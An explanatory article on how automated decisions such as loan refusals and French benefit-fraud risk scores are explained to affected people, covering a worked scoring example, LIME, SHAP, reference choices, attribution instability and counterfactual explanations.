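# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect

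## How an automated decision is made, and what people ask about it

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer programs to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. An automated decision is a decision about a person that such a program makes or largely shapes, and an explanation is an account of why it came out that way. The program need not involve artificial intelligence. Some systems learn patterns from past cases, and others apply rules that people wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both as automated decision-making systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

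The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about. She seldom operates the program and may not know it exists. The decision system is everything that turns data about her into a decision: the data, the model, the threshold, any further rules and any human reviewer. A fault can occur in any of these parts, so an explanation of the model alone may miss it.

Some of these systems affect a large share of a country's population. France's family benefits funds, the Caisses d'allocations familiales (CAF), pay 13.8 million households every month, and a risk score helps their staff choose which files to inspect. According to CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score prompted 166,000 checks in 2024. These were nearly half of inspectors' on-site checks but under 1% of all the funds' checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons.

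Two British regulators surveyed financial firms for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of firms had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The results are based on self-reports from about 100 firms. A bank's agent may not make decisions about customers, so the survey measures how widely firms use the technology rather than how many people it turns down.

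### From data to decision

An invented applicant, Anna, asks a lender for a loan. The lender gathers data about her from the form she fills in, from its record of her bank account and from an outside register of unpaid debts. It boils these down to three features, a feature being one piece of information about a person that a model takes as input:

- I is 1 if her income exceeds 30,000 euros, otherwise 0.
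- D is 1 if a debt-collection entry is on file, otherwise 0.
- L is 1 if her bank account is older than three years, otherwise 0.

The model is the rule that turns the features into a score. This lender's model is short enough to print:

score = 500 + 100·I − 150·D + 50·L − 100·D·(1 − I)

Everyone starts with 500 points. In the last term, D·(1 − I) equals 1 only for an applicant who has a debt-collection entry and does not have the higher income. An entry therefore lowers the score by 150 points for applicants above the income limit and by 250 points for those at or below it. The threshold, where the decision changes from no to yes, is 480. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible kinds of applicant.

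| I | D | L | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 550 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 250 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 300 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 600 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 650 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 450 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | approve |

Anna has I = 0, D = 1 and L = 1. Her score is 500 − 150 + 50 − 100 = 300, which is 180 points short. If the lender employs a human reviewer, the reviewer now sees the result and may decide differently. Otherwise the score alone determines the decision. The lender refuses Anna and sends her a notice of the outcome, perhaps with some reasons.

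The debt-collection entry belongs to another person with the same name.

Real lenders usually derive their weights from past loans. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out the reasoning behind such a system. The lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and nobody can observe that on the day she applies. So it estimates the probability of repayment from features that correlate with repayment, and says yes if the estimate is high enough. In their notation, the lender approves when

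p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x̃ stands for the feature values on file, p̂ for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold. The tilde and the hat are there because the values on file may differ from the applicant's true values, and the estimate may differ from the true probability for people with those values. Anna's points correspond to p̂ on a different scale.

Somebody also has to choose what the model predicts. The French funds' current model, in service since January 2026, estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least 600 euros over at least six months. Its designers fitted it to 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked, 18% of which showed such an overpayment. They left out sex, address and nationality, and they froze the model so that it does not update on the results of the checks it prompts. The score leads to an inspection, and only the inspection can lead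 to a change in the household's benefits.

### Where errors enter

Anna's case goes wrong at the start, in the data. The formula works as its designers intended, and with the correct value, D = 0, Anna would score 550 and get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues list this kind of data error among the ordinary ones in lending, along with outdated employment details and duplicate entries in a credit history. Applicants usually cannot spot such mistakes because they know only the values they entered themselves.

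Features lose information even when the data are accurate. An income of 29,900 euros and one of 9,000 euros both become I = 0. Anything the lender did not turn into a feature, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, has no effect on the score.

The model can also be wrong, since it generalises from a limited number of past cases to a new person. Its target can leave things out too. The French model targets only overpayments, although a quarter of the money that the funds' checks corrected in 2024 was owed to households. CAF defends this choice by saying that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. People can dispute that reason, but a household that asked why its score was high would not learn it from the list of variables.

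A threshold produces a different kind of mistake. Even if a lender had perfect data and knew the true probabilities, refusing everyone with less than a 90% chance of repaying would still turn away many people who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the level of the threshold as an ethical choice about how much risk of error to accept, and improving the model does not remove that choice.

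The EDPS is doubtful about human review as a safeguard against all this, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program to sort job-seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't. A reviewer at Anna's lender would be in a worse position, because he would see a low score and a debt-collection entry that explains it, with nothing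 on his screen to suggest that there is a second person with the same name.

A decision is therefore not a human one just because a person takes part in it. According to minutes published by CAF, the ethics committee of the French funds was warned in November 2025 of a real risk that a decision will count in law as automated if the score is decisive, even when a person is involved.

The notice comes last, and its wording can hide or reveal an earlier error. "Your score was too low" is true but gives Anna nothing to check. If the notice instead mentioned the debt-collection entry on her file, which would be just as true, she would know at once that something was wrong.

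### Why the person cannot see the reasons

A decision is opaque to a person when she cannot see why it came out as it did. The cause can be secrecy, technical complexity, or her lack of training. People often confuse these three causes, but addressing one may do nothing about the others.

Secrecy means that someone knows how the system works and does not tell. Organisations usually do this to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and to stop applicants from gaming the system, according to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). An organisation can end secrecy whenever it likes. The French national fund had refused to release the code it was using, but on 15 January 2026 it published the source code of its current risk score, as a coalition of its critics acknowledged in a statement on the website of ENAR, the European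 Network Against Racism. Sometimes, though, the organisation that makes the decision does not know how the system works either. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

Complexity is another obstacle. Wachter and colleagues point out that a modern machine-learning model can contain millions of variables that depend on one another. Publishing them all would not let even an expert work out why someone was refused.

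The reader's lack of training matters even when the model is public and fairly simple. CAF chose a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, because people can read it. One of its two component models has 17 variables. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital-rights group that opposes the system in court, says the fund released four programs, two of them containing the coefficients, and a note that lists an odds ratio for each variable. An odds ratio is the number by which a variable multiplies the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 2 raises a risk of 18% to about 31%, but a reader who takes it to mean "twice as likely" will arrive at 36%. The group's lawyers and statisticians can work with this material, but most of the households that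 receive the benefits probably cannot.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Anna's formula is one example, and another is a points table like the one people can use to calculate their own score at SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow, because it is too complex or because it is kept secret. The same model can therefore be interpretable to the lender's analyst, who can work out Anna's score on paper, and a black box to Anna, who has never seen the formula.

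When a model is interpretable and open to inspection, the explanation can come directly from its formula. For a black box, developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output, often by slightly altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. A post-hoc explanation can be clear but wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually did, and simplifying it for readers tends to make it less faithful.

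Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) defines local explainability as explaining a model's behaviour for one specific input, and global explainability as an attempt to describe the reasoning of the model as a whole. "A debt-collection entry takes away more points at lower incomes" is a global explanation of the lender's formula. Anna needs a local explanation, such as "You lost 250 points because of the entry on your file."

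### What people want to know

The explanation Anna needs also depends on what she wants to do with it. Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help the affected person understand why the system reached its decision, give her grounds to contest it, or tell her what to change to get a better result next time. Anna may only want to understand the decision. If she wants to act, she can either dispute it or accept it and work towards a different one.

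Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision, and it assumes the present decision is correct. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong and asking the organisation to reverse it, which European law gives people a right to do in some cases. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that researchers have worked far more on recourse, and suggest several reasons, including that organisations have little incentive to hand out evidence against their own decisions. Advice on how to earn more points would be a poor answer for Anna, because she would be rearranging her finances to make up for a stranger's debt.

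People who are new to these systems ask about more than the model. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an Austrian program, never put into live use, for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, and half considered a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Each participant could question a researcher for half an hour and then voted on whether to adopt the system. They wanted to know what it was for, who was responsible for it, what its use would lead to and whether the data were correct. None of these questions was in the team's starting catalogue, which other researchers had compiled from AI developers and designers. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, and those who saw low risks asked how it operated. All of them were judging a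 system in advance, and none had just received a refusal, so the study is better evidence of the range of people's questions than of which ones matter most to someone in Anna's position.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reviews earlier research in which users also prioritized understanding a model's inputs over its internals. Anna would need to know what counts as a debt-collection entry, and where the lender got it, before an explanation of its weight in the decision could help her.

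Developers have other uses for explanations. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that local explanations went mostly to the engineers who built the models, for debugging and checks before release. In one lending case the recipients were loan officers. Data scientists also hoped that explanations would help them notice when incoming data drifted from the training data, and help get their models through internal audit. The interviews are seven years old, so the balance may have shifted since, and many of the organisations belonged to one network, the Partnership on AI.

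*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes supervisors' and auditors' need for formality and accountability, which can clash with the simplicity end-users want and the efficiency developers care about. An auditor of Anna's lender would ask whether debt-collection entries predict missed payments across thousands of customers. They may well do so, and the model could pass the audit without anyone looking at Anna's file.

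## Explanations that credit or blame each input

Removing the debt-collection entry from Anna's file would raise her score by 250 points, from 300 to 550. Moving her above the income limit instead would raise it by 200. Doing both would add only 350, because the last term of the formula subtracts 100 points for the combination. The formula does not determine which feature to blame for those 100 points.

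A feature attribution is a local explanation that assigns each feature a share of the score. The features with the largest shares usually become the stated reasons for the decision. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for computing attributions, can both work on a black-box model because they need only its outputs.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply for cases close to one particular person. The method has five steps:

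1. Make many copies of the person's data, each with some features altered.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the real person.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
5. Read off the weights of the simple model as the explanation.

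In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to the person x, L is g's error in imitating f near x, and Ω is a penalty for g's complexity.

With only eight possible applicants, a program can use all of them as copies of Anna. Suppose each altered feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. The best-fitting weighted sum is then

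484 + 180·I − 230·D + 50·L

This gives Anna 304 points, close to her real 300. For an applicant with the higher income, no entry and an old account, it gives 714 instead of 650, which doesn't matter much because the fit only has to be good near Anna. But the weights depend on what counts as "near", which is a setting. If all eight applicants count equally, the weights become 150, −200 and 50. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME relied on rules of thumb for such settings, and proposed SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") as a more principled alternative.

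### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The features take the place of the members, and they divide the gap between the person's score and a reference score. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the person's own values and the rest vary as they do in a reference population. The second bracket is therefore how much the average score changes when feature i is also fixed at the person's value. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are fixed one at a time in random order.

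Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have I = 1, one fifth have D = 1 and half have L = 1, independently of one another. Their average score is 535. Fixing Anna's account age adds 25 points at whatever stage it happens. The effects of income and the entry depend on which comes first:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Income before entry | 535 → 475, or −60 | 475 → 275, or −200 |
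| Entry before income | 375 → 275, or −100 | 535 → 375, or −160 |
| Average | −80 | −180 |

The attributions are −80 for income, −180 for the collection entry and +25 for account age. They sum to −235, and 535 − 235 = 300.

Lundberg and Lee call that exact sum local accuracy, and it is one reason to use the method. Another is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's attribution must not fall. They showed that, once the treatment of missing features is fixed, only the Shapley formula satisfies both properties and gives absent features zero attribution. LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy and consistency.

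### The reference changes the reasons

The formula leaves open what Anna's score is compared with. If the lender compares her with a single approved applicant who has the higher income, no entry and an old account, the gap to explain is 350 points rather than 235. A comparison with another approved applicant, one who has a collection entry but a higher income, gives a very different answer:

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Collection entry | Account age |
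|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 535 | −80 | −180 | +25 |
| I = 1, D = 0, L = 1 | 650 | −150 | −200 | 0 |
| I = 1, D = 1, L = 1 | 500 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. An attribution explains a difference between the applicant and the reference, so a feature they share gets no credit or blame. Account age drops out of the second row because both people have old accounts. The entry, which is the only false item in Anna's file, also drops out of the third row.

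The usual reference is the average applicant, which is an odd choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no case whose output equals the average. In this example, no combination of the three features gives the average score of 535. The average also includes other applicants the lender refused.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They built their own model of default risk on data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, and assumed a threshold that would accept 15% of applications. They then explained why a high-income borrower, whose predicted risk was 0.28, would be refused. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower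 with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The main reason, the number of recently opened accounts, was the same in both comparisons, with attributions of 0.10 and 0.11.

Averaging attributions over many references can also hide a feature's importance. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of day had a tiny average attribution because its positive and negative effects cancelled out, yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references.

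Approved applicants are an obvious comparison for US lenders, who must give refused applicants the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors and divides the gap between the applicant and an approved profile among them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real approved applicants, and notes that the Shapley rule does not determine which of them to pick. When features are grouped, an applicant who sees a large share for "revolving credit" cannot tell whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

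Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the reference deliberately. That seems right in principle, but Anna would need to know a lot about the lender's other customers to choose well, so in practice the lender will choose for her.

### Correlated features

Anna's calculation assumed that the features were independent. Real features tend to be correlated, and when they are, the developer has two ways to fill in the features that are not yet fixed.

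One way to choose values for the features not yet fixed is to draw them from people who resemble the applicant in the features already fixed. Merrick and Taly show the problem with this using a toy model that recommends hiring every man and no woman as a furniture mover. The model ignores lifting ability, but all the good lifters in the invented population are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability, so a model that discriminates purely by sex appears to rely equally on both.

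The other way is to draw the missing features without regard to the fixed ones. Sex then gets 0.10 and lifting gets zero, which is faithful to the model. However, the program may query the model about combinations of features that almost never occur, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

Correlation between features also makes attributions vary from one training run to the next. If two features carry much the same information, the model may rely more on the first after one run and more on the second after another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, income can rank first about half the time. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that, under such correlation, no ranking can at once reflect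 the individual model, survive retraining and put every feature in order. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

Caraker and colleagues don't attribute the reversals to SHAP, which describes each model correctly. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties between interchangeable features, which brings reversals below 1%. But unless the lender also decides by averaging those models, the stable explanation given to a refused applicant describes an average that was not used to make the decision. Their results also concern a feature's importance across the whole model, so they do not show how often one person's reasons would change.

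### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

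The team then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed even more on German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

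LIME and SHAP disagree less in newer comparisons on credit data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that the two methods shared six of their top ten features on the German Credit dataset, where several variants of SHAP agreed on all ten.

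Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how the score would move if a feature changed, while SHAP divides the gap between the score and a reference score among the features. Anna's account age therefore gets 50 from LIME and 25 or 0 from SHAP without any error. Almost all of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees accepted that the numbers were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which features ranked highest. A person who receives a short list of reasons would presumably expect that too.

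### Repeated runs and retrained models

An exact Shapley calculation for Anna needs only eight scores, but the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. With 30 features, there are over 500 million subsets of the other features to consider for each feature. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use a random sample of subsets, and usually a sample of reference people as well, so two runs on the same model and applicant can give different results.

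Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example from the German Credit dataset in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. One run attributed a confident refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run attributed the same refusal mainly to three different inputs: savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

That seems to be an extreme case for this dataset, where the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs for the same type of neural network. On a larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it stayed first in only 70% of runs, and two runs had different leading features in 43% of comparisons. The numerical attributions had barely changed, but several features had almost equal shares, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

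Hwang and colleagues used 100 randomly sampled reference people per run, in line with SHAP's own tutorials. Replacing the random sample with a compressed summary of the data made runs agree far better. But on Give Me Some Credit, at least 78% of the resulting top-three lists differed markedly from those computed with the full data, so stability alone is a poor test of quality. The researchers recommend repeating the calculation and reporting the spread. One of their configurations took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender could repeat the calculation several times for each person it refuses.

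LIME has the same weakness, probably in a worse form. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced uncertainty in LIME's explanations to the random copies. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. These are relative judgements based on the literature, and the 4 looks generous for the sampled versions that Hwang and colleagues tested. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when developers sort numbers into bands, as Anna's lender does with income. With three bands, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution shifted, enough to reorder the middle of the list but never the top. With five or more bands, LIME's output changed no more than it did between two ordinary runs.

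Retraining gives similar results. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the accounts of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, changing only the random seed. The credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of them. The feature with the fifth-best average rank ranged from fourth to ninth, and one in the middle of the list took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The rankings still scored 0.98 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect.

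Such a high figure can mislead, because agreement about dozens of irrelevant features inflates it. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measures stability separately for the full list of features and for the top five, using models that predict how goods travel. A linear model ranked all 47 features most consistently, but two tree-based models were the most consistent about the top five. Their top-five sets had overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76 between retrainings, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.38 for a neural network. Both of these retraining studies ranked features across all cases, so their findings apply more to reports about a model than to the reasons one applicant would receive.

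### Attributions that look harmless

A developer can hide discrimination by exploiting how LIME and many versions of SHAP work. These methods query the model about artificial people, whose combinations of features are often unlike those of real applicants. The developer can build a model that detects the artificial people and applies an innocuous rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The attributions then describe the innocuous rule. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that both methods are open to attack.

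*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers built the model and its explanations together, so that the explanations always looked harmless. The paper adds that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards. An auditor who sees only the finished attributions has nothing to compare them with.

Simpler ways of manipulating explanations don't change the decisions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that ordinary data preparation, such as grouping ages or recoding categories, changes how important a feature appears, and calls doing this deliberately a "data engineering attack". Choosing a convenient reference is another way. If Anna's lender wanted to keep an unreliable debt register out of its explanations, it could compare her with the approved applicant who also has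 an entry, and every number in the explanation would still be correct.

### The case for debugging and model review

Defenders of attributions mostly point to how developers use them. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with machine-learning training. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

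"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The program was right 94% of the time on posts from the original collection, but only 57% of the time on websites from elsewhere. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. People with no machine-learning training then marked words to delete, and the program was retrained without them. After three rounds of about four minutes each, it did much better on the websites.

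These successes do not require every attribution to be exactly right. The snow shows up across many pictures, and a developer who suspects it can collect new pictures and test the idea. A reviewer of a credit model can likewise rerun SHAP, switch references, or remove a feature and see how the predictions change. Even an unstable ranking is useful, since it may reveal that two features are interchangeable. Günther and colleagues prove limits on what local explanations reveal about complex models, but they accept that these limits may matter little in debugging and exploratory work. They worry more about legal settings, where the recipient has to rely on the explanation.

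Anna would receive one list from a single run, which used a reference she did not choose. Based on their results, Lin and Wang recommend that if a feature ranks high but its rank is unstable, the lender should examine it further before citing it to a customer.

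## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

Attributions divide up Anna's score but don't show what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation names a change in a person's data that would have led to a different decision. Anna would have passed the threshold of 480 points with either an income above 30,000 euros (500 points) or no debt-collection entry (550 points).

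Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 that automated decisions be explained by describing what would have changed them. They borrowed the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy. Here, it is the world that differs least from reality while giving the applicant the outcome she wanted.

### Finding the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual for a person with data x, a program keeps the model f fixed and looks for altered data x′ that solve

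min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the person needs, and d is the distance between the real and the altered data. The first term penalizes missing the score, and the second keeps the changes small. The program raises λ, the weight on the penalty, step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search starts from random values, and different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals.

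Everything now depends on what counts as near. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature k typically lies from its median in the data. Dividing by it puts euros and years on one scale, so a change counts as small if people differ a lot in that feature anyway. Adding up plain differences rather than squares favours solutions that alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

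They tried several distances on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one student with a poor prediction, the program looked for the nearest data that would give an average one:

| Distance | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (the student's real data) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
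| Squared differences, divided by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Plain differences, divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is far outside the range of real grades. The unscaled distance produced it because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as a small one.

Anna's two changes are equally near if d simply counts altered features, but scaling can make one nearer than the other. If half of the lender's applicants have the higher income and a fifth have a debt-collection entry, as before, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by them puts the income change at a distance of 2 and the removal of the entry at 2.5. The formula fails with the MAD because most applicants have no entry, so the MAD of that feature is 0 and the program would have to divide by zero. If a developer patches this by treating the distance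 as infinite, the program will never propose removing an entry, and the lender could end up reporting only the income without meaning to hide anything.

### The case for counterfactuals

Even the tiny law-school network has 941 weights, but the explanation for the student fits in one sentence: with an exam score of 34.9, the prediction would have been average. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once, and its truth doesn't depend on a choice of reference applicant, as an attribution's does. A lender can give this kind of explanation while keeping its model secret and making it as complex as it likes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) acknowledges these advantages before criticising the method, and adds that the method seems to let firms automate their explanations.

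Counterfactuals help applicants too. A standard reason on US refusal notices, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", leaves them guessing how much more they need, while a counterfactual gives the amount. It can also point them to an error in their data, so they don't have to check everything the lender holds. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation.

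Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out any model of cause and effect. Accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and they wanted to show how far one can get without them. This defence holds up well when the explanation is used to account for a past decision, since Anna would have got the loan at a higher income, whatever makes incomes rise. The defence is weaker when she uses the explanation to plan.

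### Several true answers

Both of Anna's counterfactuals are true, and the lender decides which one she reads. If it reports only the first, she will look for better-paid work while a stranger's debt stays on her file. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that data errors tend to be random, so nothing ensures that a person's counterfactual will mention the erroneous item. Sensible-looking rules may even exclude it. Developers often restrict the search to features that people can change, and a lender might well leave out collection entries because applicants cannot simply delete accurate ones.

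A feature's absence from a counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that the feature didn't matter. In the law-school example, the final counterfactuals for both Black students included being white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change their race, even though the same model had scored them.

A lender can also choose the explanation that serves its own interests, which Huang and Grote, borrowing a term, call "explanation hacking". In an example from Barocas and colleagues, the changes that would have got an applicant a loan at 12% may differ from those that would have got her one at 5%, and the lender could explain how to get whichever loan earns it more. She might never learn that a cheaper one was possible.

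Several counterfactuals are better than one, and Huang and Grote would also let people ask the model their own what-if questions. They would limit the number of questions, because an outsider with enough answers can reconstruct the model. Eight questions would reveal every decision that Anna's lender can make.

### From changed data to changed circumstances

A counterfactual meant for recourse has to describe something the applicant can do. People can't become younger, so the program must hold features like age fixed. Even when people can change a feature, they can seldom do so directly. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites Karimi and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals tell people what needs to be different but not how to make the change.

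Barocas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a lender that considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who needs a higher income can move to a better-paid job, but that resets his time in the job, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, his income and time in the job both increase, and a smaller raise than the lender advised may be enough. Anna has a similar problem. A higher income gives her 500 points only while her bank account is more than three years old. If she switches banks in the meantime, she drops to 450 and is refused again. The advice would not have mentioned the account, because the account did not need to change.

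Deciding which change is "nearest" requires further assumptions. Depending on the lender's data, an extra year in a job may count as equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income or to 10,000, and neither figure reflects what the applicant would have to do. Staying in a job may improve an applicant's credit score but harm them if they need another employer's health insurance. Applicants can also hurt their chances by going beyond the suggested change. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more.

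How hard a change is also depends on the person. Anna would get the same advice whether she earned 29,900 euros or 9,000. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that changes of similar size can take two people very different amounts of time, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) repeats an older worry that the people who most often need recourse have the least time, money and energy for it. Making a model's predictions fairer does not necessarily help, according to *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), which compared the recourse that different credit-scoring models offer.

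A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. Unlike a lawyer, the lender would also have no duty to use the information in her interest.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when the program that writes the explanations lacks relevant information. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship, and chose courses for them to take before reapplying. The program did not know the course timetable. Students were accepted about as often whether their counsellors saw one counterfactual or a plain list of the main reasons. But when the timetable clashed with the recommended courses, counsellors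 who saw the counterfactual got their students accepted later, apparently because they followed it instead of looking for a quicker route. Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate but did not remove the delay. Participants liked the plain list least, so asking people which explanation they prefer may be a poor way to choose one.

### Advice that expires

Following an explanation's advice can take years, and by then the lender may have a different model. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) treats a second application as a new decision, made under hidden conditions that may have changed since the first.

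Even retraining on the same data can invalidate advice, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, a problem called predictive multiplicity. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 24 similarly accurate linear models on the German Credit data and looked for changes that refused applicants could make within a fixed limit on effort. A change that satisfied a single model existed in 92.5% of cases on average, but one that satisfied all 24 existed in only 57.2%. When the limit was two and a half times as high, Jabbari's method found a change that satisfied all 24 in 99.7% of cases, so extra effort can give applicants some protection against retraining.

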